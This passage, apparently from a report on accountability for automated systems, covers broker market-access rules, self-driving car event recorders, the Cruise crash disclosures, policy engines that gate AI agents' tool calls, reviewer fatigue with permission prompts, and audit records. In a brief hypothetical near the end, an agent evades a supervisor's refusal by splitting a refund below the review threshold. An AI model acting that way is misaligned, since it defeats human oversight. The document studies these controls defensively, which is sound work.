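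It is hard to establish whether certification improves controls. The Knight case shows that a chief executive can sign in good faith while essential controls are missing. It doesn't show how often certification prompts repairs, because there is no enforcement order when an executive delays signing until engineers fix a limit. The burden on firms is easier to see, although the SEC let brokers reduce it by combining this certificate with others in one document. These include the yearly certificate on supervisory systems required by Rule 3130 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Combining certificates saves effort but also makes it easier to sign them all as a formality.

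Certification also did less than one might expect to hold an individual accountable. The SEC brought its case against the brokerage alone, and the brokerage paid. In Bovens' terms, the signature identified someone a forum could question, but the organisation bore the formal consequences. Whether directors breached a duty of oversight is a separate matter of company law.

The chief executive's certificate is worth more when it follows a test, and FINRA's 2022 guidance, *Market Access Rule*, describes periodic testing of market access controls as the basis for it. Even a crude test might have been enough at Knight. Someone could have sent SMARS a stream of duplicate orders away from the live market, or tried to exceed the firm's capital limit, and checked whether anything stopped them.

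### AI agents at brokers

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, starts from the position that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Orders that an agent sends to an exchange through a broker would therefore have to pass the same kind of limits that SMARS lacked, and the broker could not excuse a bad order by saying that a language model chose it.

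Beyond that, FINRA mostly suggests practices for firms to consider, such as storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and having people check the results. For agents, it suggests considering how to monitor their access to systems, where to require human oversight, and how to track and restrict their actions. Recording versions matters because Knight's losses began with one server running different code from the other seven.

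In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, published a follow-up post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He listed the kinds of agent that brokers were beginning to explore, including some that form trading strategies and carry out the trades. He warned that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. The post created no new legal requirements.

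FINRA gave more specific guidance in its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026. By then, a quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the report suggests that firms keep detailed logs of agents' activity, limit their access to systems, and give them no access to systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts. A firm that followed this advice could not use the trading agents on Ruppert's list. The advice is not a ban, but a broker that gives an agent access to its trading systems should now expect to have to explain why.

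FINRA also suggests "clear shutdown authority", which could have helped Knight's technology team. The policy would need to specify when to shut a system down as well as who may do it. Knight's staff kept looking for the cause of the problem while the system traded, and someone with clear authority to disconnect it might have done the same without an agreed point for shutting it down.

The SEC has been less specific about agents. Its examination priorities for 2027 include "super intelligence threats" alongside more familiar subjects such as conflicts over fees, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). The SEC uses these priorities to tell firms what its inspectors will look at, and they do not add to the rules.

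The strictest requirements cover only part of what an agent might do at a broker, because Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies only to orders on their way to a market. Changing a customer's address or moving cash between accounts falls under FINRA's Rule 3110, which more generally requires the broker to maintain a reasonably designed system of supervision. The broker could use a policy engine to meet that requirement, but the market access rule would not require one for these actions.

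Even for trades, the limits work best against errors like Knight's, which were obvious from the numbers. If an agent misunderstood a client and ordered the wrong company's shares, in a sensible quantity and at a fair price, the order would pass every check on price, size and capital. The broker would have to discover the mistake afterwards and work out from its records why the agent made it. FINRA warns that an agent's many steps of reasoning can make this difficult.

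## Self-driving cars and the record of who was in control

A broker might have to read thousands of steps to find out why an AI agent bought the wrong shares. The rules for self-driving cars start from a much narrower question, whether the person or the software was driving at a given moment, and a short list of events is usually enough to answer it.

### What the car has to store

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), was the first international rule on automated driving. UNECE's vehicle standards also influence countries outside Europe, such as Japan. The 2023 version of the regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver can stop driving but must stay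 in the seat, ready to take over.

Every car with such a system needs a recorder that stores an entry for each of these events:

- the driver switches the system on
- the system switches off, because the driver used the off switch, steered, accelerated or braked
- the system asks the driver to take over, because of an expected event (such as a motorway exit), an unexpected one (such as roadworks), a system failure, an absent, unbuckled or unresponsive driver, or the driver's use of the pedals or indicator
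- the system reduces or ignores the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the car detects a collision, or something triggers its separate crash recorder
- the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it brings itself to a stop
- the system or the vehicle fails severely
- the car changes lane, abandons a lane change or deliberately crosses a lane marking (mostly stored only if something goes wrong within 30 seconds)

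Each entry includes the type of event, the reason where one applies, the date, and the time to the second. Investigators must also be able to tell which version of the software was running. The data must survive a crash of standard severity and remain readable without the car's main power supply. The manufacturer must also protect it against tampering.

The regulation is less strict about how long the data is kept. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote, 2,500 entries cover about six months of use, but the manufacturer only has to document the capacity it chose.

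The system cannot start unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the system must prompt the driver to take over. Knight's router, by contrast, could trade whether or not anyone could follow what it was doing.

UNECE defines the recorder as a way to determine how the system and the driver interacted. In 2022 a UN working party agreed that the main aims were to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the group accepted that others might use the data to decide liability but did not make this a primary goal.

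### A takeover request and a crash

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h when it detects roadworks. After the crash, an investigator downloads these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System switched on |
| 14:31:00 | Takeover request, unexpected event |
| 14:31:06 | System switched off, driver steered |
| 14:31:08 | Collision detected |

The entry at 14:31:06 shows that the driver took control two seconds before the impact and was driving when it happened. The takeover request at 14:31:00 did not transfer control, because the system has to keep driving until the driver responds. If the driver does nothing, the car starts bringing itself to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request.

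The recorder's clock may be wrong by up to a second, which matters when an investigator compares its entries with records from a phone or another car's camera. The error matters less for the order of events in the same car, since the recorder must preserve their sequence even when two entries have the same timestamp.

These four lines don't show why the car crashed. The system may have noticed the roadworks too late, or the driver may have steered into a barrier that the car would have missed. At 100 km/h a car covers about 55 metres in two seconds, so it may already have been too late for anyone to avoid the collision. The entry would look the same in each case. Reading "driver in control" as "driver at fault" puts the driver in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

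Newer rules require more evidence. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. UN News (2026) reports that it requires a data recorder and obliges manufacturers to keep monitoring how their vehicles perform on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group working on recorders agreed during the drafting to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. Images could show an investigator when the roadworks came into view, but not why the software took as long as it did to react.

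Insurers mostly want to know whether the system was active. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a British call for evidence, explains how this affects compensation. If the system was active and caused the crash, the insurer compensates the victims, who can include the person in the driving seat, and may then recover the money from the company behind the system. If it was inactive, the driver claims on an ordinary policy and usually gets nothing for their own injuries. In the example, the entry at 14:31:06 could therefore leave an injured driver without compensation.

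Such a claim may also come long after the recorder has overwritten the entry. People in Britain generally have three years to sue over an injury, so the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, recommended keeping the relevant data for 39 months, which leaves three months to retrieve it. The department is considering this and whether to make companies share the data with insurers.

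### How Britain moves responsibility out of the driving seat

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates control from responsibility. It calls the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, this person is not criminally liable for how the car drives. They must still be awake, sober and licensed, and they remain responsible for unpaid tolls and for where they leave the car parked.

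With a ten-second limit for taking over, the Act would treat the crash differently depending on when it happened. At 14:31:04, before the driver had reacted, the system was driving and the driver would be immune. At 14:31:08 the driver was in control, but would still be immune if the crash resulted from something the car had done earlier and the driver's own conduct had not fallen below that of a careful and competent driver. If the driver had slept through the request and the car had crashed at 14:31:12 while stopping itself, the system would have been in control but the driver's immunity would have run out. (The driver would get it back if the crash happened because the car dealt unsafely with the lack of a response.)

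So a driver may be innocent despite being in control, or guilty despite never touching the wheel. To apply these rules, a court needs the recorder's entries, but it must also judge what a careful driver could have done in two seconds. In a criminal case, people who claim the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. The best proof is in the car's recorder, and UNECE leaves the rules on access to national law.

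An "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, is responsible for how the car drives itself. A public register must name one for every authorised vehicle. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and it has general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive safely and legally. If the car runs a red light, the government can order the company to make changes, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. The government can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion alone while it investigates.

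For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act lets the government license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. One company may be both the authorised entity and the operator. The Department for Transport expects some operators to contract out maintenance or even remote operations, but the operators would remain ultimately responsible.

### Monitoring and the duty to tell the truth

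The government must monitor the general performance of self-driving vehicles, publish its conclusions every year and investigate incidents that might justify enforcement. Two existing agencies will probably do much of this work. The Department for Transport expects operators to report incidents themselves, but regulators may also use police reports, cameras and complaints from the public. These other sources matter because a company with something to hide may not report everything. Separate inspectors will look for the causes of crashes without assigning blame, as air and rail accident inspectors do.

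Under the Act, the government can demand information from a company or require a particular employee to attend an interview. A company commits an offence if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, or fails to provide required safety information. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but it has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if accurate information would have disclosed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

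The government may also require each company to nominate a person, with their consent, to be responsible for the information. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, the nominated person commits it too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

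The British scheme goes well beyond the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed. An executive who passed on a false assurance in good faith would need to show what they had done to check it, which gives them a strong incentive to question engineers closely. Companies could also respond by nominating someone who can take the blame but lacks the seniority to get answers. The department has said it expects the nominee to be a "senior person", but that only partly guards against this. The nominee is responsible for information, and the Act does not require the company to name anyone within it who is responsible for the driving.

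Most of this is not yet in operation. At the end of May 2026, the official text of the Act still marked the part containing the whole regulatory scheme as not in force. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, which requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The government published a draft for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Regulations for a smaller scheme, covering permits for automated passenger services, were due to take effect earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. The government launched a pilot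 programme the same month, as Future Transport News reported in *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*.

### Cruise had the video

Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled, had far more evidence about a 2023 crash than UNECE's recorder would have provided. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

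The car had no driver, so the automated system was clearly in control. UNECE's rule does not cover city streets. Even if it had applied, a log of the events it lists would have made this crash look misleadingly simple, showing a collision followed by a minimum risk manoeuvre. Stopping out of the way of traffic is usually right after a collision, and only the video and sensor data could show that it was wrong in this case.

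The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the city, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They planned to play the video and let officials draw their own conclusions, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it.

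The DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its report in January 2024. The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish a deliberate attempt to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Senior staff had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the original collision. The report is detailed and unflattering, which makes it more credible, but Cruise was both the client and the subject of the investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted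 to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' charitable view of its intentions.

Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle the criminal case. These fines were modest, and losing its permits probably did the company more damage. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, Cruise dismissed nine other executives the following month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

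In Bovens' terms, Cruise had forums that could question it and impose consequences, and it had excellent evidence, but it failed to explain its conduct. When people play a video without pointing out the important seconds, they leave officials to find what they themselves already know is there. An organisation would be doing much the same if it handed an auditor millions of log entries from an AI agent without mentioning the ones that worry its own engineers.

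Britain's offences would fit the written reports well. A crash report that omits the dragging is misleading about safety even if nobody intended it to be, and Cruise would have struggled to prove due diligence because more than 100 employees knew the facts. The offences would be harder to apply to the meetings, because Cruise did try to show the whole video. The 14-year offence would not have covered the woman's injuries, because they came before the false reports. It might have applied if another Cruise car had later dragged someone while regulators still lacked the information.

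### More than two controllers

UNECE's recorder can keep a short record because a car has one set of controls, and either the person or the system is operating them. Several people and programs can share in a single action by an AI agent. If the retailer's agent issues a bad refund of $1,200, the agent has chosen the amount, the supervisor has approved it, and an executive has decided that agents can issue refunds at all. The provider may also have changed the underlying model the week before. No entry like "driver steered" would assign the refund to one of them. The log could show that the supervisor clicked "approve" at 14:31:06, but approving a payment is a much smaller contribution than driving a car.

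Control of a car is also being split among more parties. The Department for Transport describes remote assistants, who might identify an object for a driverless car or suggest a path around it, and remote drivers, who might steer it themselves. For remote assistance, the department wants the system to keep final responsibility for how the car drives. That would settle legal responsibility where the timestamps alone could not, because the assistant and the software would both have shaped what the car did.

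Some features of the recorder transfer to agents quite easily. An organisation can refuse to let an agent run unless its log is working, and can store the software version and the reason for each handover to a person. It can also set a deadline for human approval and decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. That decision is often simpler for an agent than for a car, since a refund can wait until morning, while a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. Halting trading software carries a similar risk, because the firm may still hold billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

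The list of events would have to be much longer for an agent, and choosing which events to log is a separate problem. Even a very good list would not identify a single controller if there wasn't one. Britain's approach to cars doesn't depend on finding one, because the register lists the answerable company before the vehicle drives anywhere. A retailer could similarly name the executive who must explain bad refunds before it lets its agent issue any. The log would then help the executive explain a bad refund and help the board check the explanation.

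## A policy engine that checks an agent's actions before they take effect

An executive who must explain bad refunds will also want to prevent them. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a policy engine that checks every tool call before it runs. A layer of code around each tool sends the calls to the engine. Any such engine can only apply rules that somebody has written, so much of the responsibility for an agent's conduct moves to the people who write them.

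### What a rule can take into account

Kaptein and colleagues define each policy, numbered j, as a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- Pᵢ is the path so far, meaning every step the agent has completed on this task.
- s∗ is the action the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is the organisational state, which holds facts about the organisation's other agents that this agent's path does not contain.

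The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly).

Suppose an agent must not email anyone outside the company after reading restricted data. A prompt stating this rule is not a policy function, because it doesn't evaluate anything. A fixed permission is a policy function, but it uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so no combination of permissions can make the ban depend on whether the agent has already read restricted data.

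The only fact the engine needs from the path to apply this rule is whether the agent has read restricted data. It can store this as a yes-or-no flag and update it after each step, so it doesn't have to recheck thousands of earlier steps. The function returns 1 if the flag is set and the agent proposes an external email, and 0 otherwise.

Sometimes a different agent took the relevant step. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. If an advisory agent that has read about a deal hands a task to a trading agent, the bank may break this rule even though each agent stays within its permissions. The engine can catch this only if the organisational state covers both agents.

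Kaptein and colleagues also require the functions to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same result. An auditor can then rerun a rule on the recorded inputs and check the engine's decision.

The paper is purely conceptual, but the point about permissions follows from the inputs a permission uses, so it doesn't need an experiment. Only trials can show whether organisations can write good path-dependent rules and how often those rules would stop the wrong action.

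### A refund allowed, held or blocked

Suppose the customer's sofa cost $1,200 and the retailer has two rules. A refund above $1,000 scores 0.6 until a supervisor approves it. A refund scores 1 if it would bring the total repaid on an order above the purchase price. The engine allows actions that score below 0.5, blocks those that score 0.9 or more, and holds the rest.

| Proposed refund | What the engine finds | Score | Decision |
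|---|---|---|---|
| $180 for a scratched leg | No earlier refund on this order | 0 | Allow |
| $1,100 for a broken frame | Above $1,000, with no approval in the path | 0.6 | Hold for the supervisor |
| $700 for a torn cover | Another agent repaid $600 on this order last week | 1 | Block |

The $700 refund is below the $1,000 limit, and nothing in the agent's own path is wrong. The engine can block it only because the organisational state includes the earlier refund.

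If the supervisor approves the $1,100 refund, the approval becomes a step in the path. The engine evaluates the payment again, the score falls to 0, and the money goes out. The retailer also has to decide how long an approval lasts. *AGATE* (2026) describes an engine in which an approval covers one exact action in one session and expires by default after 30 minutes or three uses. For refunds, the retailer should probably allow only one use, because a second would pay the customer twice unless another limit blocked it.

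Someone chose the 0.6 in this example because it falls between the two cut-offs, so it does not mean that a $1,100 refund is 60% likely to break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the engine from Kyvvu, the company where two of them work. Its scores reflect how serious a concern is, and nobody has checked them against actual violations. That would require a large collection of paths on which people had marked the real violations, and none that large exists yet.

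Choosing scores gets harder as the number of rules grows, because the engine combines them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

This gives the probability of violating at least one rule, provided the violations are independent. Suppose the fraud team scores refunds on new accounts at 0.3, and the finance team scores refunds outside office hours at 0.3. Neither rule alone would hold a payment, but together they score 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the engine holds every refund made outside office hours on a new account, although neither team decided that it should. Kaptein and colleagues list such interactions among the problems they have not solved. They advise running a new rule in a mode that only logs its results before letting it stop anything.

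An engine that blocked every action would prevent every violation but make the agents useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose that an organisation get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violating tasks within a risk budget, B. A board could approve a figure like this, but until someone calibrates the scores, it would not know how B relates to the number of bad refunds.

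### What existing engines check

*Understanding Cedar policies*, part of AWS's documentation for a policy engine it sells, gives an example in which only a user called John may process refunds, up to a limit of "$500 or less". The rule printed underneath permits only amounts below 500, so the engine would refuse John a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless in a teaching example, but the same mismatch can occur between the policy a manager approved and the rule an engine enforces. Staff could watch the engine for months and see it enforce its rule correctly. To find the error, an auditor would have to compare the two texts or try a $500 refund.

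This engine denies any action that no rule permits, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. As AWS describes them, rules can use the caller's identity, the tool and details of the request, such as the amount. They go well beyond a simple permission, but they do not use the agent's earlier steps, so they could not express the email rule. The engine in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) also receives a few counters of recent calls, but these are still far less than the agent's full path.

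Google uses a language model as the judge instead. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a preview version in November 2026. According to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026), the model receives the conversation so far and the company's rules in plain language, and a proposed action must also fit the user's original request. This check could catch a refund for a customer who had only asked for a delivery date, which no limit on amounts would catch. But a language model may give different answers to the same question, so an auditor may not be able to reproduce a decision. Kaptein and colleagues would treat the model's verdict as one more step in the path, and a deterministic rule could then use that verdict.

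### The Aegis measurements

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested Aegis, a policy engine they had built. It works with 14 frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. When an agent calls a tool, Aegis allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a reviewer for up to five minutes while the agent waits.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 curated attacks | Aegis blocked all 48 before they took effect |
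| 500 harmless calls | Aegis wrongly flagged 6, or 1.2% |
| 1,000 consecutive calls | Median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% under about 23 milliseconds |

The delay is small compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model often takes to respond. Even over a path with 1,000 steps, it would add only about eight seconds. Yuan and colleagues ran the engine locally, so one in a distant data centre would be slower. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports less than a millisecond per call for its own engine, but that figure covers only evaluating the rules, while the Aegis figure also includes the round trip to the engine.

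The perfect score on attacks is less informative. "Curated" means that the researchers selected the cases, drawing on documented techniques and earlier benchmarks. The result shows that Aegis recognises the kinds of attack its developers had in mind, but not what share of real attacks it would stop, because real attackers are not limited to those kinds. Even if the 48 cases had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be consistent with Aegis missing up to about 6% of real attacks. Yuan and colleagues accept that Aegis may miss new variants.

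The test also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a refund to the wrong customer. The checks that Yuan and colleagues describe examine each call on its own, apart from a limit on calls per minute. Their measurements are good evidence that software can intercept calls quickly, but they don't test the path-dependent rules that Kaptein and colleagues want. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Aegis, conclude only that such controls are feasible to build. They acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tools and would be stronger if outsiders repeated the tests.

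### What a 1.2% error rate costs

Even an error rate of 1.2% can create a lot of review work in a large organisation, because its agents make so many calls. If a company's agents make one million harmless calls a day, an engine with this error rate wrongly flags 12,000 of them. Reviewing each for three minutes takes 600 hours, a full day's work for 75 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers also have to handle the holds that the company actually wants, such as refunds above $1,000.

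The estimate is rough because it rests on six errors. Even if the 500 test calls had been a random sample of the company's own traffic, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 2.6%, which would mean roughly 30 to 160 reviewers. The calls were not a random sample, and all six errors came from legitimate database queries that matched the same detection pattern. A company's error rate might therefore be much lower or higher, depending on how often its agents write such queries.

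Seventy-five reviewers would also be enough only if requests arrived evenly and nobody took a break. With a five-minute limit, a request that arrives just as every reviewer has started a three-minute review will expire before anyone can finish reviewing it. The company would have to staff for its busiest minutes or let some harmless work fail.

Each reviewer would handle 160 requests a day, almost all harmless, and could easily stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who spends three minutes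 on each request would reach the fiftieth after two and a half hours.

The comparison is imperfect because the testers were doing coding tasks in an artificial environment, whereas reviewing requests would be the whole job of the company's reviewers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, a reviewer would probably give the hundredth request of the day less attention than the first.

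Changing the rule would be much cheaper. Yuan and colleagues suggest making exceptions for particular tools and keeping the pattern in force elsewhere. One such exception might make most of the 75 reviewers unnecessary, but someone should have to justify it because it would also relax a check.

### Who answers for rules, thresholds and exceptions

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises that security, compliance and operations teams can set rules without changing an agent's code. They can write a rule in ordinary language, and software converts it into a formal one. Kaptein and colleagues similarly suggest a library of templates, so that a compliance officer only has to choose a rule and fill in the values. This lets people who understand the policy set the rules, but it also makes them responsible for daily operations, which compliance officers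 usually are not. A new rule applies to every agent at once, so a compliance officer who mistypes a refund limit can affect every refund the agents process.

Amazon's reported rule would have required a senior engineer to sign off on each AI-assisted change. With a policy engine, the person most responsible is often the one who set the rule. Whoever set the $1,000 limit has to explain every smaller refund that went out without review. That person should also be able to show that the rule in the engine matches the policy the executives approved, and a signature on the policy is not enough to show this.

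Whoever lowers a threshold should have to show that enough people are available to review the extra requests. If the risk function persuades the retailer to lower the limit from $1,000 to $200, the engine will hold many more refunds. The supervisor will have less time for each but will still be the easiest person to blame.

Exceptions are harder to track because people tend to grant them one at a time to get work moving. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, and Anthropic's automated mode now sets aside the broadest ones. A company could prevent users from granting themselves exceptions like these by requiring someone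 else to approve each one, with a reason and an expiry date.

Somebody must also decide in advance what happens when the engine fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that agents should then stop if regulation requires the controls. The retailer can probably tolerate a stoppage, but the choice would be harder for a company whose agents keep a hospital's supplies moving. Its executives should make that choice rather than leave an engineer to improvise during a failure.

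de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose a fuller division of duties for banks. The three work at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, but write in their own names and do not claim that the bank uses their scheme. They separate the people who do a task from those who answer for it:

| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it |
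|---|---|---|
| Specify the policies | Responsible AI, compliance, legal and business risk staff | Board and senior management |
| Set each agent's authority | The business that uses the agent | The same business |
| Run the engine and contain problems | Platform or control team | Business and risk control |
| Monitor the agents' combined results | First-line monitoring staff | Chief risk officer or risk committee |
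| Change policies after incidents | First-line control or policy owner | Risk committee |
| Keep human reviewers competent | Senior managers and staff training | The same managers and trainers |

Internal audit tests these arrangements but does not operate them, consistent with the Three Lines Model. The scheme is useful because it covers tasks that companies easily overlook, such as keeping reviewers in practice. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a credit analyst who has not made a lending decision for years cannot meaningfully review an agent's decisions. They suggest testing reviewers' competence before automation begins and giving them regular practice on realistic cases.

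The scheme is weaker on who answers for the engine. Business and risk control share that duty, so after a failure each could reasonably have expected the other to act. A risk committee is also harder to question than a person. The researchers do say that each task should be traceable to a named human role, and a company adopting the scheme would need to insist on this.

### When every agent complies and the result is unfair

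A policy engine checks actions one at a time, even when it takes the path into account. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that every agent can pass every check while the bank as a whole treats a group of customers unfairly. In their example, two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories, so the bank's estimates for its members are less certain. Each agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from an applicant's score. The check on each agent tests only whether applicants with the same final score get the same decision.

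Suppose two applicants both have an estimated score of 0.60 and the pass mark is 0.50. If the bank subtracts a penalty of 0.3 times the uncertainty, an applicant with an uncertainty of 0.30 has a final score of 0.51 and gets the loan, while one with an uncertainty of 0.65 has a final score of about 0.41 and is refused. Every check passes because each agent treats applicants with equal final scores the same way, yet the bank approves fewer people from the group with short histories.

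This shows that passing such checks does not guarantee a fair result overall, but the example has less to do with multiple agents than the paper's framing suggests. A single agent with the same penalty would produce the same gap, because the fault is in the check, which ignores how the agent arrived at the score. The researchers acknowledge that their example is mainly about shared signals and measurement quality.

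Their simulation lets the gap grow by having 200 scoring components adjust their penalties in response to the same signal about the bank's losses. The difference in approval rates between the groups rose from 0.05 to 0.41 even though no check failed. When the simulation also monitored that difference and reduced the authority of some components whenever it exceeded 0.05, the gap stayed at about 0.052. But the components were formulas rather than language models, and the settings made their penalties rise over time, so the widening gap was largely built in. The monitor also had immediate access to the exact gap, which a real bank would have to estimate from incomplete data. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the figures as an illustration, not an estimate of what happens in real lending.

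The retailer could have a similar problem if one agent rates how certain it is that a claim is genuine and is less certain about new customers. The refund agent might then follow its instructions and ask for more proof when certainty is low. New customers with honest claims would get fewer refunds, even though neither agent had broken a rule.

A policy engine is a poor remedy for this, even if its organisational state includes each group's refund rates. No single refusal makes the pattern unfair, so the engine has no obvious action to block. The retailer would have to change the rule about uncertainty, or how much proof the refund agent asks for. The product owner of either agent would see only decisions that followed the rules. Someone therefore needs both the duty to compare refund rates between groups of customers and the authority to change rules that span several agents. In the researchers'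 scheme, the chief risk officer or a risk committee answers for such monitoring.

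## What an audit-ready record of an AI agent contains

A risk officer needs records of thousands of refunds to compare groups of customers, while an auditor investigating one bad refund needs a very good record of that one. Logs, the raw entries that software writes as it runs, are often inadequate for both purposes. In *Auditable Agents* (April 2026), Nian and colleagues work out what an auditor needs to reach a verdict.

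### The verdict and its five conditions

They write the verdict on an action as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each symbol stands for something the auditor has to establish, and each depends on a different condition. For the $1,100 refund that the retailer's policy engine held for a supervisor, the verdict might look like this:

| Symbol | Condition | Auditor's question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | The agent refunded $1,100 for a broken sofa frame |
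| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The engine held the payment until a supervisor approved it |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | Yes |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The agent, the product owner who runs it and the supervisor |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Yes, the record has a signature and shows no changes |

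Any one condition can fail while the other four hold. Suppose the supervisor refuses a $1,100 refund, and the agent then proposes a $990 refund that goes out without review. The record may describe the $990 payment accurately, but if it omits the refusal, the payment looks routine. An auditor who saw both steps would ask whether the agent had worked around the supervisor.

Nian and colleagues attach measures to each condition. The main ones are:

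- **Action coverage rate:** the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Its companion, record fidelity, is the share of necessary details that survive for those actions. A log that lists every refund but no amounts has full coverage and poor fidelity.
- **Lifecycle phase coverage:** the share of phases, such as a hold, a retry or an approval, that the record shows. Gap burden adds up the length of the missing phases.
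- **Structural policy decidability rate:** the share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record.
- **Attribution completeness:** the share of actions for which the record shows the whole chain of responsibility.
- **Integrity strength:** a level from 0 to 3 for how well the record resists undetected changes.

The retailer cannot calculate coverage from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions are missing from it. The retailer would also need a separate count, such as the payment system's list of refunds.

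A system counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on each of these measures. Nian and colleagues let each organisation set the thresholds but give no guidance on how to do so. They have not carried out a complete audit of a working system, so nobody yet knows how practical the measures are.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

The retailer requires a supervisor to approve refunds above $1,000, but its log might store each approval and its time without recording who gave it.

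In that case, either the supervisor approved the $1,100 refund, or a colleague with no authority over refunds approved it from their own account. Both possibilities leave exactly the same log, so any method that uses only the log must reach the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. The auditor can only report that the rule is undecidable from the log.

More log entries do not help unless one of them records who approved the refund. The retailer could log every database query and every call to the language model and still be unable to show that it followed the rule for any large refund.

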